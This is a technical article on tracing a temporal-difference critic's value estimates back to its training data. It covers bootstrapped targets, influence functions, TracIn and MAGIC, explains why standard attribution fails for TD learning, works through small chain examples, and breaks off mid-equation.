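# Tracing a temporal-difference critic's value estimates back to its training data

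## Critics, bootstrapped targets and data attribution

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from numerical rewards. Many of its methods include a critic, a learned function that predicts future reward from the agent's current situation. Data attribution studies which training data produced a given output of a trained model. Most of its methods come from supervised learning, where every training example has a fixed label. Critics instead learn mostly from targets that contain their own earlier predictions, so the value estimate for one situation can depend on a reward received many steps away, in another episode, by an older version of the agent.

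### Returns and bootstrapped targets

At each time step $t$ the agent finds its environment in a state $s_t$, chooses an action $a_t$ according to a rule, its policy $\pi$, and receives a reward $r_t$ and a next state $s_{t+1}$. One recorded step of this kind, $(s, a, r, s')$, is a transition. The run of transitions from the start of an episode to its end is a trajectory. The return from time $t$ is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow,

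$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return for an agent that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. Its companion $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The difference $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ is the advantage of that action, and an estimate of it usually comes from a critic. The critic itself is an approximation to $V$ or $Q$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, in modern systems the weights of a neural network.

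The plainest way to train one is to wait for the episode to end, add up the discounted rewards that the agent actually received, and move the prediction towards that sum. This is Monte Carlo estimation. For a simple table of values and a learning rate $\eta$, the update is

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \eta\,[\,G_t - V(s_t)\,].$$

The target $G_t$ is a label like any other, because it comes entirely from one trajectory and doesn't change when the critic does. As Murphy explains in *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it has high variance because the return adds up many random rewards, and it can't be computed until the episode ends.

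Temporal-difference (TD) learning uses a target that is ready after a single step:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \eta\,[\,r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\,].$$

Here $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$ is the bootstrapped target, and the bracket, target minus current prediction, is the TD error $\delta_t$. For a critic with parameters $\theta$, the update becomes $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\delta_t \nabla_\theta V_\theta(s_t)$. The target also depends on $\theta$, but the update treats it as a constant and differentiates only the prediction $V_\theta(s_t)$. The update is therefore called a semi-gradient, and Murphy points out that it is not a gradient step on any objective function. If training converges, it converges to the TD fixed point, where the average update is zero. Intermediate schemes use several observed rewards before relying on a prediction.

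A corridor example in Murphy's overview illustrates the difference. The corridor has three states, $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, with a goal beyond the last. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0. The discount is 0.9, the learning rate is 1, and all values start at zero. The algorithm is Q-learning, a TD method whose target uses the best action in the next state. In the first episode, the agent eventually steps from $s_3$ into the goal, and the value of that step becomes 1. In the second, it moves from $s_2$ to $s_3$, and the value of that move becomes $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. In the third, it moves from $s_1$ to $s_2$, and the value of that move becomes $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. This last update used a transition with zero reward, so the 0.81 comes from the reward in the first episode, passed back through the second episode's transition from $s_2$ to $s_3$.

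### Replay, target networks and off-policy evaluation

Deep reinforcement learning adds two devices that lengthen this trail. A replay buffer stores past transitions, and the training loop draws random batches from it. The loop can therefore use one transition in many updates, some long after the agent recorded it, and the buffer mixes data from many older policies. A target network is a delayed copy of the critic, with parameters $\bar\theta$, that supplies the prediction in the target $r + \gamma V_{\bar\theta}(s')$. The training loop either refreshes the copy at intervals or updates it as a slow moving average of the critic's parameters. The copy is meant to stabilize training, because without it every update to the critic would also change the target.

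Off-policy evaluation is the task of estimating the value of one policy, the evaluation policy, from data that a different policy collected. It matters where trying out a policy is dangerous or unethical, as in a hospital. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, work mainly with fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which they credit to Le and colleagues. FQE is a sequence of ordinary regressions. In round $i$ the inputs are the recorded state-action pairs and the labels are

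$$y_i = r + \gamma\,\hat q_{i-1}(s', \pi_e(s')),$$

where $\hat q_{i-1}$ is the fit from the round before and $\pi_e$ is the evaluation policy. Each round, looked at alone, is supervised learning. The dependence on distant rewards lies in the labels, and each further round lets in rewards from one step further away.

### What a single number leaves out

A trained critic returns one number per query, without a record of the rewards that produced it. With a discount factor of 0.9, a value of 0.81 may represent a guaranteed reward of 1 two steps later or an immediate reward of 1 that arrives 81 percent of the time, or it may simply be wrong.

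The missing record is a practical obstacle in medical evaluations. Gottesman and colleagues observe that off-policy evaluation in health care still often fails to separate obviously good policies from obviously bad ones. Error bounds are of limited help because they are either too wide to be useful or rest on assumptions that hospital data violate, such as the absence of unobserved confounders. Gottesman and colleagues propose finding the transitions whose removal would change the estimate most and showing them to clinicians. Clinicians can do little with a policy value alone, but they can read a patient's chart and judge whether a recorded change is typical or looks like a measurement error.

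Someone debugging an agent similarly needs to know where an inflated value came from. It may come from a corrupted reward, which can be fixed by deleting or correcting a record. It may also come from the algorithm. Q-learning takes a maximum over noisy estimates, so an action can look good through noise alone. Murphy also describes a seven-state problem in which every reward is zero and the critic's parameters still grow without limit, because TD updates on data from another policy feed the critic's errors back into its targets. That dataset has no faulty record to delete or correct.

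Attribution could also help determine whether an agent's critic rates a state highly because of the reward that the state leads to. Suppose a robot's critic gives a high value to the corner with the charger. That value may come from rewards that followed docking, or from rewards at a workbench that happened to stand in the same corner during training. The value would be the same in both cases, and the robot's behaviour might be too, as long as the workbench stayed in that corner.

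### Units and outputs

The unit of data used for attribution can be a single observed reward, a transition or a whole trajectory, and the choice changes the result. In the corridor example, suppose the data hold exactly three transitions, one for each step towards the goal, and training runs to convergence. The last reward supplies all of the 0.81 at $s_1$, with weight $\gamma^2 = 0.81$. This is its reward share, and the two zero rewards have no share. But the estimate depends on all three transitions, since deleting any one drops the value at $s_1$ to zero. Each transition therefore has an effect of $-0.81$, and the three effects add up in magnitude to three times the value at $s_1$.

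Reward shares exist only when the estimate is a weighted sum of observed rewards. Gottesman and colleagues show that this is true of FQE with nearest-neighbour averages. Trajectories are the natural unit of attribution when the data are grouped by patient or episode. Importance sampling, the other main family of off-policy estimators, also works with trajectories, taking a weighted average of their returns. Removing a trajectory removes its rewards and every connecting step it supplied to other trajectories.

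A transition's influence also depends on which output is measured. Gottesman and colleagues distinguish a transition's individual influence, which is its effect on the estimated value of one state-action pair, from its total influence, which is its effect on the estimated value of the policy. The total influence is the average of the individual influences over the starting states, with actions chosen by the evaluation policy. A transition can therefore strongly affect the estimated value of one rare state but barely change the policy's estimated value. The output can also be the agent's choice of action. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value is sensitive only to differences between values, so a data item that raises every action's value equally changes the estimates but not the choice.

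### Attribution formulas from supervised learning

The standard formulas concern a model with parameters $\theta$, trained on examples $z_1, \dots, z_N$ with a loss $\ell(z,\theta)$ for each. The output of interest, such as the loss or the prediction on a test example, is written $f(\theta)$. All of the formulas take the label inside each loss as given, an assumption that causes problems for temporal-difference critics.

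The reference point is removal influence, the change in the output when one deletes an example and repeats the training:

$$\Delta_i = f(\theta(D \setminus z_i)) - f(\theta(D)).$$

Leave-one-out attribution measures how a model's prediction would change if one example were removed from its training data. Computing this for every example takes $N$ further training runs. Training is also random, so two runs on the same data generally produce different models. The usual remedy is to average over runs, but *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) shows that an average can hide changes in the distribution of predictions. In a small regression problem, removing the example with the largest effect on the distribution moved the average only modestly but sharply widened the spread between runs. A different example had the largest effect on the average.

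Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought an old tool from robust statistics to this problem. Suppose training has reached the minimum $\theta^*$ of the average loss. At that point the gradients of all the examples cancel. Lower the weight of $z_i$ slightly and the cancellation fails by an amount proportional to $\nabla_\theta \ell(z_i,\theta^*)$, so the minimum shifts until the curvature of the loss makes up the difference. That curvature is the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Extending the small change linearly to full removal gives the influence function estimate

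$$\Delta_i \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z_i,\theta^*).$$

An influence function estimates how far the optimum would move if a training example counted for slightly less. The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the remaining data constrain the parameters, so an example has more effect when it pushes them in a direction that the other examples constrain weakly. Koh and Liang found that predicted changes closely matched actual ones for logistic regression on handwritten digits. However, the derivation requires a strictly convex loss and a model at the minimum, and neural networks meet neither condition. The formula also ignores training order, so it does not separate the stages when a model trains on one dataset and then another, as Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) note in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*.

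Unrolling drops the optimum and differentiates through the training run itself. Let $\epsilon$ be the amount by which one lowers the weight of $z_i$ at every step that uses it, and let $u_k = d\theta_k/d\epsilon$ be the resulting sensitivity of the parameters at step $k$, with $u_0 = 0$. For stochastic gradient descent with batches of size $B$,

$$u_{k+1} = (I - \eta_k H_k)\,u_k + \frac{\eta_k}{B}\, n_k\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z_i, \theta_k),$$

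where $H_k$ is the Hessian of the batch loss and $n_k$ is the number of times $z_i$ appears in the batch. The second term adds a disturbance whenever the example comes up. The first carries older disturbances forward, and later training may shrink them or amplify them. After $T$ steps the estimate is $\Delta_i \approx \nabla_\theta f(\theta_T)^\top u_T$. It concerns the model that the run actually ended with, converged or not.

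The corridor shows why the stopping point matters. If we delete the first episode and replay the other recorded episodes, the move from $s_1$ towards the goal has value 0 instead of 0.81 after the third. One episode later its value is 0.81 again, so the deletion no longer affects it. Under assumptions that do not include convexity, Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that influence functions approximate the result of unrolling for long training runs.

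For years, the amount of computation unrolling requires limited its use. Bae and colleagues knew of no exact application to a model with more than 300,000 parameters, and their own method replaces the full run with summaries from about six saved checkpoints. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute the exact derivative for much larger models by working backwards through training. They call this derivative the metagradient. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that its main convenience is that one metagradient can be used to predict the effect of removing any subset of the data.

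TracIn, from Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, starts from a different question. As the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) puts the contrast, other methods define influence through changes to the training set, whereas TracIn holds the set fixed and follows the parameters over time. It asks how much the loss on a test example $z'$ fell at the steps that used $z_i$. To first order, with one example per step, that is

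$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z_i, z') = \sum_{t:\, z_t = z_i} \eta_t\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z',\theta_t) \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell(z_i,\theta_t).$$

A positive score means that training steps on the example reduced the loss, or reduced the predicted value if that is used in place of the loss. The commonly used version sums over a few saved checkpoints instead of every step, which can reduce accuracy (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). The first-order approximation worked well on a small digit classifier, where Garima and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.978 between predicted and actual loss changes per step.

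TracIn does not track how later training alters the effect of an earlier change to the parameters, so it needs no Hessian and taklittle compute. For the same reason, TracIn's score for an example can disagree with the effect of removing that example without either being wrong. Garima and colleagues give the case of near-duplicates, where deleting one copy changes almost nothing because the other has the same effect on training, while TracIn credits both.

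Which of these methods a researcher can use depends on what is still available from training. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, distinguish between access to the training algorithm, access to checkpoints, and access to the final model alone. A researcher with the training algorithm can measure an example's contribution by retraining. They argue that a researcher with only the final model can ask only how sensitive the model is to the example, meaning how differently it would change under a little further training with and without that example.

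### The linear datamodeling score

Researchers have often tested attribution methods on side tasks, such as finding mislabeled examples. Garima and colleagues gave 10 percent of an image dataset wrong labels and ranked the examples by each one's influence on its own loss. The top fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80 percent of the wrong labels, while the top fifth for the other methods contained less than half. Finding wrong labels is useful, but Bae and colleagues caution that it is often unclear how such tasks relate to predicting the effects of removing training examples.

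They rely instead on the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which they take from Park and colleagues. One draws $M$ random subsets $R_1, \dots, R_M$ of the training data, retrains without each, and compares the measured outputs with the summed attribution scores $\hat\Delta_i$ of the deleted items:

$$\mathrm{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{\mathbb{E}[f(\theta(D\setminus R_j))]\big\}_{j=1}^{M},\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_{i \in R_j} \hat\Delta_i\big\}_{j=1}^{M}\Big).$$

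Here $\rho$ is the Spearman rank correlation and the expectation is over the randomness of training. Researchers average the result over many test examples. A score of 1 means that the method puts the removals in the right order, and 0 means that its order is no better than chance. The test takes a lot of compute. Bae and colleagues used 100 subsets and retrained between 5 and 100 times for each, a total of 500 to 10,000 training runs.

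Ilyas and Engstrom report an LDS of 0.96 for MAGIC when they remove random 1 percent subsets from an image classifier's training data, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. On Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, MAGIC reached 0.97 and the older methods did no better than random guessing. Because the LDS measures only rank order, a method can score well and still be badly wrong about the size of an effect, and Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale the older methods' predictions before plotting them beside the true losses. Their comparison also fixes the initialisation and data order, so the target is one specific model. Older methods predict an average over runs, which probably lowers their scores here.

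MAGIC is accurate only if training is smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles its effect. Many standard training routines are not smooth, and Ilyas and Engstrom argue that for these routines, no method that adds up scores of single examples can accurately predict the effect of removing examples. They therefore train with a smoother variant of the routine. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) also finds that the validity of the scores depends on the training recipe.

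## Why bootstrapped targets break standard attribution

Influence functions rest on five assumptions. The model's parameters minimise a sum of losses, one per example. Each example's label stays the same whatever the model predicts. The loss's matrix of second derivatives is symmetric and positive definite, so the loss curves upwards in every direction. The examples are drawn independently. The model's output changes smoothly as an example loses weight. A critic trained by TD learning can violate all five. When the critic is linear and has reached its TD fixed point, linear algebra solves much of the problem. Uncited derivations and worked numbers below are original calculations from the definitions.

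### A root in place of a minimum

*Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (Chen and Maguluri, 2026) places TD learning and Q-learning in a family of algorithms that solve an equation $\bar F(x) = x$ from noisy samples of $\bar F$. Minimising a convex function also fits this form, because it means finding a point where the gradient is zero. But an equation can have a solution without being the zero-gradient condition of any objective.

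A linear critic makes this visible. It has the form $V_w(s) = \phi(s)^\top w$, where $\phi(s)$ is a vector of features describing the state. Write $\phi_i$ and $\phi'_i$ for the features of the start and next state in transition $i$, with $\phi'_i = 0$ if the episode ends there. Summed over the dataset, the semi-gradient update is $b - Aw$, with

$$A = \sum_i \phi_i(\phi_i - \gamma\phi'_i)^\top, \qquad b = \sum_i \phi_i r_i,$$

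and the TD fixed point is $w = A^{-1}b$. If $b - Aw$ were the downhill direction of some objective, $A$ would be that objective's Hessian, and Hessians of smooth functions are symmetric. But $A$ pairs each state with its successor, and most successors do not lead straight back, so $A$ is generally not symmetric.

The influence function survives this, since its derivation needs only a condition that the trained parameters satisfy. A sum that equals zero will do. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Policy Fitted Q-Evaluation with Differentiable Function Approximators*, analyse FQE in this way, as the root of a system of equations, and obtain a statistical theory that covers neural networks. For a general critic, transition $i$ contributes $g_i(\theta) = \delta_i(\theta)\,\nabla_\theta V_\theta(s_i)$ to the update, and the fixed point is where the contributions sum to zero. To first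 order, removing transition $j$ moves that point by

$$\Delta\theta \approx -A_\theta^{-1}\,\delta_j\,\nabla_\theta V_\theta(s_j), \qquad A_\theta = -\sum_i \frac{\partial g_i}{\partial \theta}.$$

Deep learning code wraps the target in a stop-gradient, which makes automatic differentiation treat it as a constant. Standard attribution software that differentiates this loss twice therefore omits the target's dependence on $\theta$ and returns frozen-target attribution. Deleting the stop-gradient does not help, because the result is then the Hessian of an objective the critic was not minimising. The correct $A_\theta$ comes from computing $g_i$ with the target held constant, then differentiating $g_i$ everywhere $\theta$ appears, including in the target.

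All of this assumes that the critic has reached its fixed point. With a constant learning rate, Chen and Maguluri's bound on the mean squared error includes a term, proportional to the learning rate, that does not shrink with further training. A critic trained this way may keep moving around the fixed point, and in a single retraining this noise could easily hide the effect of one transition. Even in supervised learning, influence functions match the average effect over training runs only under conditions that often don't hold in practice, according to *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024).

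### Labels that move

With bootstrapped targets, deleting one transition changes the labels of the transitions that remain, which does not happen in ordinary supervised learning. In FQE, for example, each round's labels come from the previous round's fit to the whole dataset. An influence function applied only to the last regression would be correct about that regression, but it would miss all of the deleted transition's effects on the labels.

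When the agent is also learning how to act, changes to its policy also change the critic's targets. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) isolates this effect by taking one recorded transition, keeping the target critics fixed, and replacing the current policy's action in the next state with a candidate policy's action. The target changes by $\gamma$ times the difference between the two actions' values, or by zero if the episode has ended. The paper's training method penalises the root-mean-square size of these changes so that increases and decreases cannot cancel.

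Some attribution methods for policies avoid moving labels by treating the critic's outputs as fixed. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) treats the critic's value and the advantage estimate as stored fields of each record, and *RL-IF* (2026) holds a reference critic and its advantage estimates fixed during attribution. This is reasonable for finding which records changed a policy in a given round, but it cannot show which earlier rewards produced the critic's value estimates.

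### Removing a transition from a linear critic

For the linear critic the effect of a deletion has an exact formula. Let $d_j = \phi_j - \gamma\phi'_j$, so that the TD error is $\delta_j = r_j - d_j^\top w$. Without transition $j$, the new weights $w_{-j}$ satisfy

$$(A - \phi_j d_j^\top)\,w_{-j} = b - \phi_j r_j.$$

Put $u = w_{-j} - w$ for the change. Substituting $w + u$ and using $Aw = b$ leaves

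$$Au = \phi_j\,(d_j^\top u - \delta_j).$$

The bracket is a single number, so $u$ must be a multiple of $A^{-1}\phi_j$. Solving for the multiple gives

$$u = -\,\frac{A^{-1}\phi_j\,\delta_j}{1 - h_j}, \qquad h_j = (\phi_j - \gamma\phi'_j)^\top A^{-1}\phi_j.$$

Gottesman and colleagues reach the same weights by correcting the inverse matrix twice, once for the $\phi_j\phi_j^\top$ part of the deleted transition and once for the $\gamma\phi_j\phi_j'^\top$ part. The one-step version is easier to interpret. The TD error is the gap between the transition's bootstrapped target and the fitted critic's estimate, and the vector $A^{-1}\phi_j$ determines how that error affects the estimates for other states. The denominator corrects for the transition's own effect on the fit, and $h_j$ corresponds to leverage in regression.

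Frozen-target attribution starts from the same $w$ and the same $\delta_j$, because the TD fixed point is also the least-squares fit to its own final targets. It then uses $H = \sum_i \phi_i\phi_i^\top$ in place of $A$:

$$u_{\text{frozen}} = -\,\frac{H^{-1}\phi_j\,\delta_j}{1 - \phi_j^\top H^{-1}\phi_j}.$$

With $K = \sum_i \phi_i\phi_i'^\top$, we have $A = H - \gamma K$, and whenever repeated FQE rounds converge from any starting point,

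$$A^{-1} = H^{-1} + \gamma H^{-1}KH^{-1} + \gamma^2 H^{-1}KH^{-1}KH^{-1} + \dots$$

Frozen-target attribution keeps only the first term. Each later term accounts for the disturbance passing through one more bootstrapped target. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, these terms shrink slowly, so the omitted terms can make up most of the effect.

### A three-state chain

Suppose a chain $s_1 \to s_2 \to s_3 \to$ end has $\gamma = 0.9$ and a separate table entry for each state. The data contain one transition from $s_1$ to $s_2$ and one from $s_2$ to $s_3$, both with zero reward, and two exits from $s_3$, with rewards 2 and 0. The value of $s_3$ is the average exit reward, 1. Discounting then gives $V(s_2) = 0.9$ and $V(s_1) = 0.81$.

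With the states in order,

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 & 0\\ 0 & 1 & -0.9\\ 0 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{-1}\phi(s_3) = \begin{pmatrix} 0.405\\ 0.45\\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The exit with reward 2 has TD error $2 - 1 = 1$ and $h_j = 0.5$. Deleting it changes the three values by $-0.81$, $-0.9$ and $-1$, so all of them fall to zero. Zero is the correct value for all three because the only exit left has reward 0.

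In the frozen-target calculation, $H$ is diagonal with entries 1, 1 and 2, and $H^{-1}\phi(s_3)$ is zero everywhere except at $s_3$. The formula correctly gives a fall of 1 at $s_3$. At $s_1$ it gives 0, because the calculation holds the target for $s_1$ fixed at 0.81. The estimate at $s_1$ depends entirely on rewards two steps away, but frozen-target attribution assigns no influence to either reward.

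Deleting the other exit, which has reward 0 and TD error $-1$, has the opposite effect. The average at $s_3$ rises to 2 and $V(s_1)$ rises from 0.81 to 1.62, even though the exit's reward contributes nothing to $V(s_1)$.

| Record | TD error | Reward share of $V(s_1)$ | Removal influence on $V(s_1)$ | Frozen-target result for $V(s_1)$ | Effect on $V(s_1)$ of adding 1 to the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
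| $s_1 \to s_2$, reward 0 | 0 | 0 | undetermined | undetermined | +1 |
| $s_2 \to s_3$, reward 0 | 0 | 0 | undetermined | 0 | +0.9 |
| exit, reward 2 | +1 | 0.81 | −0.81 | 0 | +0.405 |
| exit, reward 0 | −1 | 0 | +0.81 | 0 | +0.405 |

### Reward share, removal and perturbed rewards

The last column of the table corresponds to an older use of the word influence. To solve control problems, Munos and Moore (1999), in *Influence and Variance of a Markov Chain*, divided a continuous state space into cells, with small cells only where precision mattered. They defined influence as how much a change at one state affects the value function at other states, and combined it with a measure of how much future rewards vary to decide which cells to split. They tested the method on a hill-climbing car and on four-dimensional spacecraft and aircraft problems. Gottesman and colleagues, who cite the 2002 journal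 version, describe this influence as the change in the value function from perturbing the reward at a specific state. They stress that their own definition, based on deleting data, is quite different.

When values are stored in a table, Munos and Moore's influence is an entry of the successor representation, a matrix that gives the expected discounted number of future visits to each state from each starting state. *On the Generalization of Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) writes this matrix as $(I - \gamma P)^{-1}$, where $P$ holds the transition probabilities between states under the policy. *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* (2021) explains that the entry for a pair of states is also the value at the starting state if the only reward is 1 at the other state. For $s_1$ and $s_3$ in the chain, the entry is $0.9^2 = 0.81$. Two recorded exits share that weight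 equally, so each gets 0.405.

The general linear critic has the same structure. Let $\omega_j(s) = \phi(s)^\top A^{-1}\phi_j$ be the weight with which record $j$ bears on the value at $s$. Then

- adding 1 to the reward of record $j$ changes $V(s)$ by $\omega_j(s)$,
- the reward share of record $j$ is $\omega_j(s)\,r_j$,
- deleting record $j$ changes $V(s)$ by $-\omega_j(s)\,\delta_j/(1 - h_j)$.

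The reward share therefore depends on how far a reward is from zero, while removal influence depends on how far the record is from what the rest of the data predict. Adding 5 to both exit rewards changes the reward shares at $s_1$ to 2.835 and 2.025, but deleting either exit still changes $V(s_1)$ by 0.81 in magnitude. The zero point of a reward scale is often set by convention. In Gottesman and colleagues' intensive-care data, rewards run from $-1$ to 0, so a record with the best possible blood pressure earns a reward of 0 and has no reward share, although removing it could still change the estimate considerably.

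Reward perturbation is exact for changes of any size because values are linear in the rewards. Murphy notes that the successor representation yields the value function for any reward function as long as the policy stays fixed. Reward perturbation can show, for example, what a value would have been if a sensor had reported 1 instead of 2. But it leaves the recorded moves between states unchanged, so it cannot show what would have happened without one of them.

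### A missing link

The transition from $s_2$ to $s_3$ is the only record of what follows $s_2$. If it is deleted, the remaining equations require only that $V(s_3) = 1$ and $V(s_1) = 0.9\,V(s_2)$, so $V(s_2)$ can be any number. The removal formula is undefined in this case because $\delta_j = 0$ and $h_j = 1$, which makes it zero divided by zero.

The result then depends on the program's conventions. Retraining the table from zero gives $V(s_1) = 0$, a fall of 0.81, while continuing to train the old table leaves $V(s_1)$ at 0.81. Gottesman and colleagues' nearest-neighbour estimator assigns a value of zero when the deleted record was the only neighbour. A neural network would extrapolate from states that look similar to $s_2$, and its estimate would depend on the architecture and the initial weights.

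First-order influence functions give this transition a score of zero because they multiply by its TD error, which is zero. The same happens with all three transitions of a corridor in which every move has one possible outcome. A critic that fits a deterministic environment perfectly has no TD errors, so every transition scores zero, including the only one with a reward. Ordinary regression has the same problem when a model fits its labels perfectly. But removing the only example for an entry in a regression table leaves just that entry undetermined, while removing a transition from the corridor leaves the value of every state upstream of it undetermined.

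### Curvature that points one way

In linear regression, an example at $x$ has the same weight in the prediction at $z$ as an example at $z$ has in the prediction at $x$, because $\phi(z)^\top H^{-1}\phi(x)$ is symmetric in $x$ and $z$. In the chain, a record at $s_3$ has a weight of 0.405 at $s_1$, while a record at $s_1$ has a weight of 0 at $s_3$, because a reward affects the values only of states that can lead to it. A symmetric matrix cannot represent this one-way influence, so neither can approximations that build a symmetric curvature matrix from products of prediction gradients. The conjugate gradient method, which is commonly used to apply an inverse Hessian to a large model, has the same problem because it requires a symmetric positive definite matrix.

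Losing positive definiteness does more damage. Take a critic with a single weight, $V(x) = w$ and $V(y) = 2w$. The data hold a transition from $x$ to $y$ with reward 0 and an exit from $y$ with reward 1, and again $\gamma = 0.9$. Then

$$A = 1\,(1 - 1.8) + 2 \cdot 2 = 3.2, \qquad b = 2, \qquad w = 0.625.$$

With the exit included, training with a small learning rate converges. Deleting the exit leaves $A = -0.8$ and $b = 0$, so the fixed point is $w = 0$, and the removal formula gives the corresponding change of $-0.625$. But the TD update with learning rate $\eta$ is now $w \leftarrow (1 + 0.8\eta)\,w$, which moves $w$ away from zero at every step. Unless retraining starts at exactly zero, the weight grows without limit and never reaches the fixed point given by the formula.

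The first-order estimate is worse still. The exit's TD error is $1 - 1.25 = -0.25$ and its $A^{-1}\phi_j$ is 0.625, so the estimated change is $+0.156$, which has the wrong sign because $h_j$ is 1.25. In least squares, leverage cannot exceed 1, so dropping the denominator can make the estimate too small but cannot reverse it. TD learning does not guarantee this bound when the data come from a policy other than the one being evaluated. If the states appear in the long-run proportions in which the evaluated policy visits them, and the features are not redundant, $w^\top A w$ is positive for every nonzero $w$ and the linear update is stable, but removing records can disturb those proportions.

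Deleting data is safer when the critic stores its values in a table. Chen and Maguluri's survey relies on contraction, which means that each application of an operator brings any two candidate solutions closer together. The Bellman operator is a contraction for discounts below 1. If every state keeps at least one record after the deletion, the operator built from the remaining data is still a contraction, so its Bellman equation still has exactly one solution.

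### Linked records and switching actions

The algebra of deletion holds even when examples are not independent. Independence matters when we interpret the result as an effect on what the learner would have found in other data, or when we add the effects of several deletions. Transitions in one episode depend on one another because each begins where the last ended, so Zhang and colleagues treat whole episodes, not transitions, as the independent draws. Chen and Maguluri's basic analysis relies on the sampling noise averaging to zero given everything that came before, an assumption that fails when the samples form a chain.

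Effects of single deletions also do not add up. Gottesman and colleagues commonly found sequences in their data where removing one transition had the same effect as removing the whole sequence. To remove a group $S$ correctly, one stacks its $\phi_j^\top$ as the rows of a matrix $\Phi_S$, its $d_j^\top$ as the rows of $D_S$ and its TD errors in a vector $\delta_S$. The algebra for a single deletion then gives

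$$u_S = -A^{-1}\Phi_S^\top\,(I - D_S A^{-1}\Phi_S^\top)^{-1}\,\delta_S.$$

The off-diagonal entries of the matrix in brackets measure how the deleted transitions support one another, which a sum of single scores leaves out. For data that arrived in episodes, the natural choice of $S$ is a whole episode, but this removal still holds the other episodes fixed. If the agent was learning while it collected data, removing an episode would also have changed what the agent did next. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) identifies this as the main difference from attribution on a fixed dataset.

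The smoothness assumption fails when the target contains a maximum, as in Q-learning. In a modified example, $s_3$ has two actions. Action $a$ has the original exits, with rewards 2 and 0, and action $b$ has one exit with reward 0.9. The actions' values are 1 and 0.9, so the target for $s_2$ uses $a$ and $V(s_1)$ is 0.81, as before. Deleting the exit with reward 2 lowers the value of $a$ to 0. The maximum then switches to $b$, and $V(s_1)$ falls by 0.081, to $0.81 \times 0.9 = 0.729$. A formula that keeps $a$ as the chosen action gives a fall of 0.81, which is ten times too large.

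First-order influence can also underestimate the effect of a deletion. If the exit under $b$ has reward 1.1, the target uses $b$ and $V(s_1)$ is 0.891, so the exits under $a$ have no first-order influence on $V(s_1)$. But deleting the exit under $a$ with reward 0 raises the value of $a$ to 2, which switches the maximum to $a$ and raises $V(s_1)$ to 1.62. Capturing this effect requires recomputing the best action after each deletion and solving again until the choices stop changing, instead of using a single formula. Evaluating a fixed policy avoids the problem because there is no maximum to switch. The exact calculations for FQE use this property.

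*The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021) varies the mix of records in a four-state problem and counts how many correct actions the resulting linear critic selects. The mix affects this count even when the targets are the true optimal values, and it has a larger effect when the targets depend on the critic's own weights. This is one small constructed problem, but it measures the effect on the chosen action, which is the output that matters for behaviour.

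### Targets that restore the supervised setting

Monte Carlo targets remove this difficulty. The label is the observed return, so $A$ becomes $H$ and the least-squares removal formula is exact for a linear critic. However, Monte Carlo targets also change the value estimates. The chain's four transitions must come from a long episode that runs through all three states and a short one that starts at $s_3$. Monte Carlo estimation gives $V(s_1) = 1.62$ if the long episode earned the reward of 2, and $V(s_1) = 0$ if it earned 0. TD learning gives 0.81 in both cases, because it uses both episodes' rewards to estimate $V(s_3)$. The Monte Carlo estimate at $s_1$ is simple to attribute because it doesn't use the short episode, but using less data also makes the estimate noisier.

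Even here, the choice of what to remove matters, because a reward enters the label of every earlier state in its episode. Deleting the regression example for $s_3$ leaves the reward of 2 in the label for $s_1$, so the removal formula correctly gives no change in $V(s_1)$, even though $V(s_1)$ depends entirely on that reward. Removing the whole episode avoids this confusion. If the data come from another policy, the returns also need importance weights, and Zhang and colleagues note that the variance of plain importance sampling can grow exponentially with episode length.

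Multi-step targets sum $n$ observed rewards before adding a prediction, and the matrix becomes $\sum_t \phi_t(\phi_t - \gamma^n\phi_{t+n})^\top$. The critic's prediction is weighted by $\gamma^n$, which can shrink slowly. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the weight is 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.37 after 100. In the chain, a two-step target for $s_1$ is $0.81\,V(s_3)$, and frozen-target attribution still finds no influence from the exits. It captures the missing influence only when the target reaches the end of the episode, which makes it a Monte Carlo target. Longer targets also add variance, and when the data come from another policy, they include rewards for actions that the evaluated policy might not take.

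The remaining option keeps one-step targets but minimises the squared TD error in full, differentiating the target as well as the prediction. This objective is the Bellman residual. For a linear critic it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \big(r_i - d_i^\top w\big)^2,$$

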